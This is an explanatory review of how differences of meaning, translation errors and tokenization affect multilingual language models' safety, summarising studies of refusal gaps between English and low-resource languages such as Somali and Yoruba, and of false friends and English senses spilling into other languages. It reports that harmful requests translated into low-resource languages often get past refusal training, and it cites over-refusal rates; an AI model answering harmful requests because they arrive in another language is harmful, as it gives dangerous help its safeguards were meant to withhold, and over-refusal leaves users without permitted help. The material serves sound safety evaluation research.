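# Differences of meaning between languages, translation errors and the safety behaviour of language models

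## How words, translation and refusal work in a multilingual model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using patterns from the very large body of writing it was trained on. Most well-known models work in dozens of languages. Developers also train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud, but many models refuse less reliably in some languages than in English. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models the same harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in languages with plenty of text on the web, and 43.9% in languages with very little. Words also differ in meaning between languages, and a request can change in translation. Researchers disagree about how much of the safety problem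 those differences of meaning explain.

### Words that do not match

An ontology mismatch occurs when two languages divide the world into concepts differently, so that a word in one has no exact counterpart in the other. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), so a translator who meets English "blue" has to choose between them, sometimes with nothing in the text to indicate which is right. Polysemy means that one word has several senses, which another language may express with different words. For example, English "light" becomes German *leicht* when it means "not heavy" and *hell* when it means "not dark". False friends are words that look the same in two languages but mean different things, such as English "gift" and German *Gift*, which means "poison". A translation error is a rendering that changes the meaning of the text. For example, a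 translator might render Danish *frokost*, which means "lunch", as "breakfast", because the Norwegian word with the same spelling means "breakfast".

When a model handles a foreign-language request badly, it may have misread a word even though the text was correct. For example, it may take the German word *Gift* ("poison") to mean a present. In other cases, the translation was wrong before the model received it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 test requests in ten languages. They found that one translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a model that explains how to warm up a car has answered the request it received.

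The remaining fault is harder to see because the translation is correct but the concept differs between cultures. "Banana" translates easily into most languages, but in South-East Asia it is also an insult for someone of Asian descent who is seen as having adopted Western values, as Yong, Ermis and colleagues note in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025). Zhang and colleagues gave native speakers two labels for such cases: "concept culturally foreign", for a request that depends on something like the FBI, and "framing shift", for one that keeps its meaning but loses its threatening tone.

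Back-translation means translating a text back into its original language to check whether the meaning has changed. It would probably reveal the error in the warmed car example, but it would miss the one in the banana example because the word comes back unchanged.

### One model, many languages

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that all the model's languages share. Developers build the vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that occur often in a sample of text. As Somide explains in *The African Language Tax* (2026), a frequent sequence becomes a single token, while a rare one stays split into many short pieces, down to single bytes for scripts that the vocabulary barely covers. Somide counted tokens per word in texts with the same content and divided each language's figure by the English one. With OpenAI's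 GPT-5 tokenizer, the median ratio for African languages was 1.88, and text in the West African N'Ko script reached 8.92.

Models tend to be less accurate in languages whose words are split into more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on five subjects, and accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons. This does not prove that the splitting causes the errors, because languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) provide some more direct evidence in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. In small models they trained, the first few stages of processing went largely into putting Arabic words back together, even though they had built the tokenizer from equal amounts of text in five languages.

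A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their training text, so researchers use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a proxy. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. By that rule, Dutch and Polish are high-resource, Hindi and Arabic are medium, and Yoruba and Burmese, each with tens of millions of speakers, are low. But Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) point out in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that Qwen3, built by a Chinese laboratory, probably had a larger share of Chinese in its training text than the web figures suggest.

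Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. These numbers, the activations, are the model's internal representation of the text, and researchers can compare them across languages. Harrasse and colleagues broke them down into features, recurring patterns that switch on for particular content, and measured how evenly each feature's activity spread over five languages. Their score is the entropy

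H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ,

where pₗ is language l's share of the feature's activity. A feature that is active in only one language scores zero, and one equally active in all five scores the maximum. In their twelve-layer models the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model thus starts from the particular language, passes through a largely common stage and returns to a particular language to write its answer. Larger models seem to share more. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features became active each time, and the model shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller one did.

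The common stage need not depend on English, since Harrasse and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a model trained without any. In practice, the stage is usually closest to English, because the main language of the training text shapes the shared space. That language is usually but not always English, according to *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026). *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that high-resource languages come closer to English than other languages do. How closely languages are related probably matters too, since *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that Japanese and Korean did not fully merge into the shared space even in the middle layers.

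Other languages also pull on English. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained models on English plus one of eight other languages and found that English concepts ended up in different positions depending on the companion language. A model with partly merged languages might well occasionally give a foreign word its English sense, and tests with false friends check for this error.

### How a model learns to refuse

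Training on raw text teaches a model to continue text, harmful or not. The model learns to refuse in a later round of training, in which developers show it examples of good answers and then pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Training on these preference pairs makes answers like the better one more likely. Writing the pairs by hand is expensive, so developers often use a model to generate them. In one method, constitutional AI, a model writes a harmful answer, then criticises and revises it using a list of written principles. The original and revised answers form a pair.

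The model therefore learns to refuse from examples that are mostly in English. Whether this carries over to Swahili presumably depends on how much the activations for the two languages have in common, including the refusal direction (a direction along which activations for refused and answered requests differ). Yong and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against toxic language carried over well from one language to others, but refusal training did not.

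Safety work concentrates on English partly because labelled safety data is expensive to collect, and pairs in another language need native speakers, and often people who know the culture, to check them. Yong and colleagues also reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much safety research on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. In a 2025 count of 24 top-ranked models with published system reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Companies may do work that they don't report. Even so, safety training covers fewer languages than the models can use; a model can, for example, learn to write fluent Indonesian from web text without being trained on any refusals in Indonesian.

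A safeguard is anything that keeps a system from giving harmful help, and safety training is only one kind. Many systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful, so that the system can block what the main model would have let through. Like the main model, a guard model needs training in the user's language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites work in which English-centred guard models lost accuracy sharply when testers fully adapted the prompts to African languages.

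### Measuring refusal

The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The language gap is the difference in that rate, or in the refusal rate, between English and another language for the same requests. In Gaikwad's own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English and 8 to the same requests in Swahili. Its unsafe-response rates were therefore 0% and 10.7%, a language gap of 10.7 percentage points. With so few requests, the figures for single languages are uncertain. On a subset of 25 Swahili requests, the rate was 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. The pooled result is more certain, at 35 unsafe answers out of 375 in five languages against none out of 75 in English. Models can also be less safe in English than in other languages, and 22 of the 61 model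 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested failed most often in English.

A model can reach a low unsafe-response rate by refusing everything, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they were still refusing some requests, but not at random.

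Studies usually grade these answers with a judge model, a language model that evaluates the answers of other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score each answer from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal). Two people also graded a sample of 300 answers, and they agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. The judge used by Aziz and colleagues matched people 92.5% of the time, and it more often mistook a non-refusal for a refusal than the reverse. Errors of this size matter little for a gap of 40 points but a good deal for a gap of 5. Gaikwad used a guard model as the judge, and no Yoruba speaker checked its Yoruba verdicts.

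### Four explanations of the language gap

One explanation is that the model does not understand the request. Understanding here means only being able to restate or translate the request correctly. A model with a weak grasp of a language may recognise the topic but miss the harmful intent. A model with an even weaker grasp produces nonsense, which a judge may well count as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the unsafe-response rate for the model Aya 101 was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and attributes this to a comprehension score of only 0.28. Gaikwad dropped requests for copyrighted song lyrics for a similar reason, since the model reproduced English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

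Another possibility is that the model understands a harmful request but does not refuse it. Aziz and colleagues argue for this because they could still tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations, even when it answered. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a model that recognised the intent of a request, but this did not trigger a refusal. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech, models understood 97.0% of the English items and 89.1% of the Bangla ones, but repeated the offensive words at a rate of 92.8% in both languages. This suggests that better comprehension does not by itself lead to more restraint.

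Translation may also have changed the request. This problem mostly affects the tests, because a Swahili speaker who writes to a model in Swahili needs no translator. If bad translations caused most of the measured gap, the risk in real use could be quite different from the published rates.

Finally, the concept may be less threatening or unknown in the other culture. The translation preserves the request's meaning, but speakers of that language find it less alarming, and the training text in that language describes it with less alarm.

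*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) lists the coverage of training text, the coverage of safety training and translation quality as rival hypotheses. It adds that testing the first two properly requires information about the training in each language. Outsiders rarely have this information and must rely on indirect evidence.

An invented example shows what those signs might be. A newspaper runs a weekly prize crossword and trains its assistant to keep this week's solution back until the closing date. Testers ask for the solution 100 times in English, and the assistant gives it away 5 times. A translator puts the requests into another language, and the judge model, working from the English originals, now counts 40 failures. The gap is 35 points, and any of the four explanations could produce it:

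- The assistant picks out "crossword" and "solution" and misses "this week's".
- It restates the request perfectly, closing date included, and prints the solution.
- The translator wrote "last week's solution", which the assistant is free to give.
- Newspapers in that country print the solution beside the puzzle, so nobody there would think of the request as cheating.

The testers then ask the assistant to restate each request and ask a native speaker to check the translations. They repeat the test with corrected translations, and again with requests that a local writer has built around the sealed answers to a radio quiz. The invented results, each out of 100, might look like this:

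| Cause | Requests restated correctly | Translations approved | Failures after correction | Failures after local rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model does not understand | 35 | 97 | 40 | 40 |
| Model understands and does not refuse | 96 | 97 | 40 | 40 |
| Translation changed the request | 96 | 62 | 6 | 6 |
| Concept unknown or less threatening | 96 | 97 | 40 | 6 |

Real results mix these causes, and which requests fail is often more informative than how many. Poor comprehension or missing refusal training should raise the failure rate for most requests in a language, whereas a bad translation or a foreign concept affects only some. Asking the model to restate a request is also an imperfect check, because a model that can restate it may still not have processed it as harmful while answering. The answer alone cannot show whether it did, so some researchers examine the model's activations.

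## Tests of word meaning: false friends and senses carried over from English

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may have misunderstood a word in it. False friends are a useful test of this because their spelling doesn't show which meaning applies. For example, Dutch *brand* means "fire", and if the tokenizer uses the same token for *brand* in Dutch and English text, only the surrounding words can indicate the meaning.

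### False friends in sentences

StingrayBench, introduced in *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is an early test of this kind. Native speakers listed words that look alike in four pairs of languages: English and German, Indonesian and Malay, Indonesian and Tagalog, and Chinese and Japanese. They then sorted the words into false friends and true cognates, which also share a meaning. The test has 705 items, 446 with false friends and 259 with true cognates.

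The name comes from *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. An Indonesian speaker wrote a sentence meaning "This morning, I feel so happy". A Tagalog speaker translated it correctly, using *umaga* for "morning", and then replaced *umaga* with *pagi*. The new sentence is grammatical but odd, and means roughly "Today's stingray, I feel happy". Most false friends produced two items, one using the word correctly in the first language and one using it correctly in the second. Some words are false friends in only one of their senses. For example, *pelatih* means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay, but in Malay it can also mean "trainee".

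Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on two tasks. In one, the models received both sentences and chose which made more sense, with "both" as a third option, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the other, they received one sentence and answered whether it used the word correctly, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of the larger models were almost perfect on true cognates, but most were close to guessing on false friends.

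The high scores on cognates are weak evidence that a model knows what the words mean, because the right answer is always "both" or "yes" and a model that agreed with everything would get full marks. On false friends, the same model would score zero on the first task and about 50% on the second. Some of the gap between cognates and false friends may therefore come from a tendency to agree. The poor results on false friends are still evidence of difficulty with meaning, since a model that could tell the two meanings apart would have done better.

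Cahyawijaya and colleagues summarised each model's results for a language pair with two scores. If a₁ and a₂ are its accuracies in the first and second language, they can be plotted as a point on a graph, and θ = arctan(a₂/a₁) is the angle of the line from the origin to that point. The scores are

bias = (θ − 45°) / 45°

comprehension = √(a₁² + a₂²) / √2.

If a model is right 80% of the time in the first language and 40% in the second, the angle is 26.6° and the bias is −0.41. The minus sign means that the model favours the first language. The comprehension score is 0.894 / 1.414, or 0.63. A model that is right 63% of the time in both languages would get the same comprehension score and a bias of zero.

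Neither score means much alone. A model with 100% accuracy in one language and 0% in the other gets a comprehension score of 0.71, while a model with 50% in both gets 0.50, even though their average accuracy is the same. Random guessing gives a bias of about zero, which is probably why all the models had low bias on false friends, where most were close to guessing.

The paper's abstract says that models tended to favour the language with more training text, but the detailed results are mixed. On true cognates, the largest mT0 model favoured the better-resourced language in each pair (English, Indonesian and Chinese), while Llama 3 and BLOOMZ favoured the less-resourced one.

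Among the language pairs, models did best on English and German. They did worse on Indonesian and Malay than on Indonesian and Tagalog, even though one large training collection contained seven times as much Malay as Tagalog. Larger models did no better on the Malay pair than smaller ones. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest that Indonesian and Malay are too similar. The two share so much vocabulary and grammar that the rest of a sentence may not show which language it is in. The Danish and Norwegian *frokost* probably poses the same problem. Each pair had fewer than 200 items, however. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are only a historical baseline.

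### Words without a sentence

In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) first tested words without any surrounding sentence. They gave five open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) an English word paired with a Spanish, French or German one, and asked whether the two had the same meaning. Some pairs were cognates, some were false friends, and some were translations that look nothing alike.

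Mistral, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were right on 94% to 99% of cognates and 65% to 72% of ordinary translations, but on only 25% to 37% of false friends, where guessing would have given 50%. When the spelling was identical, as with "gift" and *Gift*, these three models and Llama 2 got every cognate right but at most 8.8% of the false friends in any language. They evidently answered "same" whenever the words looked the same. Accuracy was higher, from 24% to 85%, when the spelling differed slightly, as with English "blank" and Spanish *blanco*, which can mean "target".

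The fifth model, BLOOMZ, answered "different" to nearly everything, so it got 90% of false friends right but only 22% of cognates and 10% of translations.

A second experiment tested whether the models could pick the correct definition of a word in a named language from two options. For Spanish *embarazada*, the options were being pregnant, which is correct, and being embarrassed. Llama 3.1 did best with 65% and Llama 2 did worst with 48%; guessing would give 50%. False friends were not consistently harder than other words in this experiment.

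Tanwar and colleagues then checked whether a model that knew the meanings of both words was better at judging the pair. They used conditional entropy, H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty left about one result, Y, once another, X, is known. If X is informative, H(Y|X) is lower than H(Y). The two were about equal, and Tanwar and colleagues concluded that the models had judged the pairs by spelling and did not use meaning. The results for identical words support this conclusion. The entropy result is weaker evidence than it seems, because answers that are close to guesses are noisy and would hardly predict anything.

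The third experiment put the words back into sentences, but the sentences were in the wrong language. For example, an English sentence described a *balón* that slipped from someone's hand at a fair and floated into the sky. Spanish *balón* means "ball", but the sentence fits "balloon". Llama 3.1, the only model in this experiment, had to explain what the word meant, and two linguists classified its answers.

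When the sentence was English and the word was Spanish, French or German, the model gave the word its English look-alike's meaning in 60% to 69% of cases. The English meaning fit the sentence, so the model may simply have followed the context, and this result alone doesn't show a preference for English. In the reverse condition, where an English word appeared in a Spanish, French or German sentence that suited the foreign meaning, the model still used the English meaning in 62% of cases. It chose the meaning that fit the sentence 70% of the time for foreign words and 34% for English ones.

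This is fairly good evidence of a bias towards English, because the model favoured the English meaning even though the context supported the other one. But the evidence comes from one small model. The instructions were in English, which may have encouraged English readings, and Google Translate produced the foreign sentences from English drafts by GPT-4.

### Shared tokens

One possible cause is that the tokenizer gives the model the same tokens for both words. Tanwar and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of tokens two words share by the number of different tokens in the two together. In their five models, the average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.41 for false friends and below 0.03 for ordinary translations. The models therefore receive much of the same input for two unrelated meanings, but this alone does not show that the overlap causes mistakes.

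Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained small Dutch-English models from scratch and controlled which words the languages shared. They listed 2,806 "friends" (cognates and loan words such as *winter*) and 511 false friends such as *brand*. One model had a single vocabulary entry for every word form that occurs in both languages. A second shared entries only for friends, a third only for false friends, and a fourth only for names and punctuation. Three-quarters of the training text was Dutch, to imitate a Dutch speaker who learned English later.

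They measured how unexpected each model found a word in a sentence. This quantity, surprisal, is

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | context),

so a word to which the model gives a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Each test sentence came in two versions, for example Dutch sentences about pictures of the *brand* ("fire") and pictures of the *kogel* ("bullet"). *Kogel* exists only in Dutch, so it served as the control.

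Bilingual people usually read cognates faster than control words, and read false friends either more slowly than control words or at the same speed. Both cognates and false friends were easier for the models than control words when the two languages shared one entry for each such word. This advantage disappeared when each language had its own entry. Only the model with shared entries for cognates and separate entries for false friends matched the human pattern.

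The likely reason is that a shared entry occurs more often in training, because it appears in both Dutch and English text. When Škrjanec and colleagues added each word's English frequency to their statistical model of the Dutch sentences, the remaining advantage of false friends fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

When a false friend had one shared entry instead of two, the model's representations of it in Dutch and English sentences were more alike, although its two meanings are unrelated. The representations of the words before it stayed clearly different, so the model still had information about which language it was reading. The experiment does not show that shared tokens cause misreadings, because surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word, and a model can predict *brand* well without having the right meaning for it. The test was also small, with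 22 sentences for friends and 32 for false friends, and the false-friend sentences had produced no measurable effect in human readers.

Giving each language its own vocabulary to avoid confusion over false friends could do more harm than good. Škrjanec and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with some shared vocabulary did better at answering questions and drawing inferences than models with none, even when the shared words were false friends.

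### Senses carried over from English

English can also interfere when the words look nothing alike. The English word "match" can mean a sports competition or a small stick for lighting fires. Chinese has separate words for these, and 火柴 (*huǒchái*) means only the stick. But when asked for meanings of 火柴, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 included "sports competition" and wrote an example sentence about an important football 火柴 that evening. The question was in Chinese and did not contain the word "match", so the second meaning probably came from English.

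*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) uses the term "spilling" for errors in which a model gives a word in another language a sense that belongs only to its English equivalent. The main illustration is French *cravate*, which means "necktie". English "tie" can mean either a necktie or a cord for fastening things, and Llama 3.1 8B produced French sentences in which someone pulls a horse's saddle with a necktie and trees are bound together with neckties.

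To measure spilling, they took the 100 English words with the most senses in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and used GPT-4o to translate each into nine languages. "Tie" is not on the published list. They asked 16 models, in the target language, for exactly five meanings of each translated word, with three example sentences per meaning. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with entries from a dictionary of that language. The spilling rate is the share of meanings that the judge did not find in those entries. It ranged from 20% for Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

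Those figures do not mean that 20% to 41% of a model's word meanings come from English. The demand for five meanings forces errors. If a dictionary lists k senses of a word and k is less than five, then even someone who knows the language perfectly must invent the rest, and the lowest possible rate is

(5 − k) / 5.

This is 60% for a word with two senses and 80% for a word with only one, such as 火柴 according to Badanin and colleagues. They acknowledge that the demand is artificial. They argue that the rates can still rank models, even if they do not measure the influence of English, because all models face the same demand and a better model produces more real meanings before it runs out.

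Badanin and colleagues also looked for evidence that English was the source. They translated the meanings that the judge had rejected for Llama models into English and found about 70% of them in an English dictionary. They consider this strong support for English interference, but not proof.

The 70% is hard to interpret without a comparison. The English words were chosen for having as many senses as possible, so a fair number of invented meanings might match one of those senses by chance, particularly since the judge was told to accept close meanings. Running the same check with unrelated English words, or with another language's dictionary, would show how often this happens, but the paper reports no such control. The check also covered only Llama models, which Badanin and colleagues chose because they expected them to have a strong English bias. Some rejected meanings may also be valid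 in the target language but missing from its dictionary.

The Spanish results suggest that missing entries matter. The table shows five of the 16 models, and its last column is calculated from the published figures for all nine languages.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Portuguese | German | Mean of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 53.5% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | 30.8% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 23.5% |
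| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 31.0% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 34.4% | 27.4% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 19.7% |

Fourteen of the 16 models did worse in Spanish than in Hindi, although Spanish has far more text on the web. Claude Sonnet 4's rate in Spanish was more than twice its rate in Portuguese, a closely related language. Badanin and colleagues list uneven dictionary coverage, training data and modern Spanish's borrowing from English as possible reasons. Dictionary coverage seems the most likely, since it would affect every model.

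Qwen3-8B, a small model, ranked above GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It may have cleaner word meanings, but the judge checked only whether each meaning matched the dictionary, so a model that split one real sense into several similar ones could have scored better than a model that tried to give five different senses.

The judge agreed with native speakers on 77% of meanings and disagreed with them about as often as it rejected meanings from the best models. Four judge models ranked the tested models in almost the same order, but they agreed with one another (85% to 93%) more than with people, which suggests that they made some of the same mistakes.

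Individual cases, such as 火柴 ("matchstick") being given the sense of a football match, are more convincing than the rates. They show that models that write fluent Chinese or French can attach an English sense to a foreign word, at least when pressed for more meanings than they know. In ordinary use, the rest of the sentence helps models choose the right sense. Badanin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which very large models translated ambiguous English words at least as well as the best translation systems, and usually chose the right sense.

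### Names of people, works and places

Names raise a similar problem because some must change between languages and others must not. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) gives the example of the film *Night at the Museum*, whose Korean title means "The Museum is Alive". Korean viewers would not recognise a word-for-word translation of the English title. Such differences could matter for safety. The American television series *How to Get Away with Murder* is called *Le regole del delitto perfetto* ("The rules of the perfect crime") in Italian, and a model that did not recognise the title might mistake a request to explain it for a request for help with a crime.

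*Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) introduced XC-Translate, the largest test of such names. A later competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), used a version with more than 50,000 hand-translated sentences. The organisers picked names whose usual form in the target language can be far from a literal translation. The two main scores were COMET, for overall translation quality, and M-ETA, for the accuracy of the names.

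In *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas report a COMET score of 87.09 and an M-ETA score of 24.62 for their English to Spanish system. The text read well, but most of the names were wrong. The overall score of 38.38 matches the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either score is low. The system used a small translation model and came last of 34, so its results are weak evidence of what better systems can do. They do show that a fluent translation can get names wrong, so anyone who checks translated safety tests by how natural they sound could miss these errors.

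The most effective fix was to look the name up. In *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation*, Xu gave language models the foreign names from Wikidata, a public database, and raised name accuracy by up to 63 percentage points over the baseline systems. One version received the correct database entry for each name, which a system in ordinary use would first have to find. A second version used a separate program to find the entries. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* reports that models sometimes translated a name wrongly even when given its entry.

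Names that should stay the same are much easier. *Towards English* (2026) tested a translation model on legal texts in English and Mizo, a language of north-east India. The model exactly copied 96.7% of the 842 names and similar items that the human translation had left unchanged. But it also turned "District Councils" into "District Council", which can change which body a legal text refers to.

Most of these difficult names are titles, dishes and landmarks, chosen because literal translation fails. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model would get a name wrong in an ordinary request, harmful or not.

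Wrong names also get into the tests. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) checked Icelandic tests for language models and found a machine-translated question in which one of the possible answers, *Tyrkland* ("Turkey"), had been mistranslated. A model can lose marks because of such an error. Tests that people had translated or checked were clearly better.

### From a misread word to an unsafe answer

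None of these studies measured refusals. A search found no experiment that links a misread word directly to a refusal or an unsafe answer. Such experiments may exist, but for now the link is a reasonable guess.

The closest result comes from image generation. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes a test with Russian words that have one meaning but whose English translations have several. English "bat", for example, can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, while Russian has a different word for each. When the words were translated into English, half of the generated images contained a meaning the user had not asked for. The translations had all passed a back-translation check, so an ambiguous word can change what a system produces even when the translation looks correct. But the test covered only images, used 17 English words and did not involve safeguards.

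*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 2 models refused harmless requests more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French, and attributes the differences to uneven safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also found large differences between languages. Misread words could cause some of these refusals, but neither study traced them to particular words.

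The evidence on word meaning also calls for caution because most of it comes from Spanish, French, German, Chinese and other languages with plenty of text, where testers can find the good dictionaries and lists of false friends they need. The language gap is usually largest in languages such as Yoruba and Burmese, which none of these tests included. Models may well misread more words in those languages, but nobody can estimate how many from results in French.

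False friends and senses carried over from English affect only requests that contain the words involved, so they are unlikely to explain failures on many unrelated requests.

A simple, direct test could use the Spanish word *bomba*, which means both "pump" and "bomb". Testers could ask a model for help with a broken garden *bomba*, repeat the request with *equipo de bombeo* ("pumping equipment"), which has only the harmless meaning, and also ask the model what the device was. If the model refused only the first request and described the device as a bomb, the word would be the likely cause. If it described a pump and still refused, the problem would be in how it had learned to refuse. Similar pairs of harmful requests, one with ambiguous wording and one without, would show whether misreading a word can also make a model answer when it should not.

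## Comparisons of refusal across languages

Most multilingual safety tests use whole requests rather than single words. Testers translate a list of harmful requests, usually from English. They give every version to the same model with the same settings and compare how often it refuses or gives unsafe answers.

Because every request exists in every language, the answers come in pairs. Suppose that a model refuses b requests only in English and c requests only in the other language, out of n in total. Requests that it refuses in both languages, or in neither, cancel out, so

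language gap in refusals = (b − c) / n.

If language made no difference, b and c would be about equal, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A sample of 100 requests is enough to detect a large effect.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that the unsafe-response rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from under 1% in English to 79% in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues, who built the MultiJail test set, found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. MultiJail contains translation errors, such as "warm a car", which may account for part of that difference. Later tests also found gaps in most languages, but their sizes varied widely, partly because the tests counted different things.

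Such tests are still a small part of safety research. The 2025 review by Yong and colleagues covered one large family of language-technology conferences, where 118 of the 153 safety papers from 2024 dealt only with English. Over the five years reviewed, half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Other languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

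Testing many languages encourages researchers to report averages, which can hide a very bad result in one language. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with older harmlessness scores in ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

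### Refusals and harmful answers in Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. The requests came from two widely used English test sets, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each answer as a refusal, harmful or unclear. With 100 requests per language, the counts in the table are also percentages.

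| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Harmful, English | Harmful, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 (88 to 98) | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 78 (68 to 87) | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 71 (61 to 80) | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 (31 to 50) | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Chance cannot explain these gaps. Llama refused 93 requests in English but not in Somali, and none in Somali but not in English. But most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language rather than harmful. Across the four models, harmful answers rose only from 21 out of 400 in English to 30 out of 400 in Somali, and Aya gave fewer in Somali than in English. Dahir read the 30 harmful Somali answers and found that only nine, all from Gemma, were coherent and mainly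 in Somali.

The same answers from Llama therefore give a language gap of 93 points for refusals and 12 points for harmful answers. Both figures are correct, but someone who read only the first might think Llama helps with nearly every harmful request in Somali.

To find out why so many answers were unclear, Dahir added 50 harmless Somali requests. Only 6% of Llama's answers were on topic, and none of Qwen's were. These two models could hardly answer an ordinary question in Somali, so their results are little evidence of whether refusal training carries over to Somali. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals were probably not a response to harm.

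Gemma is the most informative case because 62% of its answers to the harmless requests were on topic. Of its 70 clear answers to the harmful Somali requests, 60 (86%) were refusals, compared with 100% in English. Gemma's poor Somali thus explains much of its 40-point gap, but probably not all of it.

The labels seem reliable for such clear-cut answers. Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 answers in a sample, although the check was not blind. Claude's safeguards stopped it from labelling 34 of the 800 answers, so Dahir labelled those by hand. The models are a bigger limitation. All four date from 2024, and Dahir ran three of them in compressed versions on a personal computer, which may have made their Somali worse.

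Gaikwad's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, agrees fairly well with these results, even though only 9.3% of the answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. The guard model that graded the answers had only two labels, safe and unsafe, so it presumably counted incoherent answers as safe. The 9.3% should therefore be compared with the 12% of Somali requests that Llama answered harmfully in Dahir's test. That test used 100 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, a range that includes Gaikwad's figure.

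Most of the unsafe answers in Gaikwad's experiment came from requests that included a background passage. These produced 24 unsafe answers out of 125 (19%), while ordinary requests produced 11 out of 250 (4%). A longer text gives a translation program more chances to make mistakes and a small model more text to misread, but the experiment could not test either explanation. Gaikwad did check whether two translation programs broadly agreed on each request, and dropping the requests on which they disagreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points.

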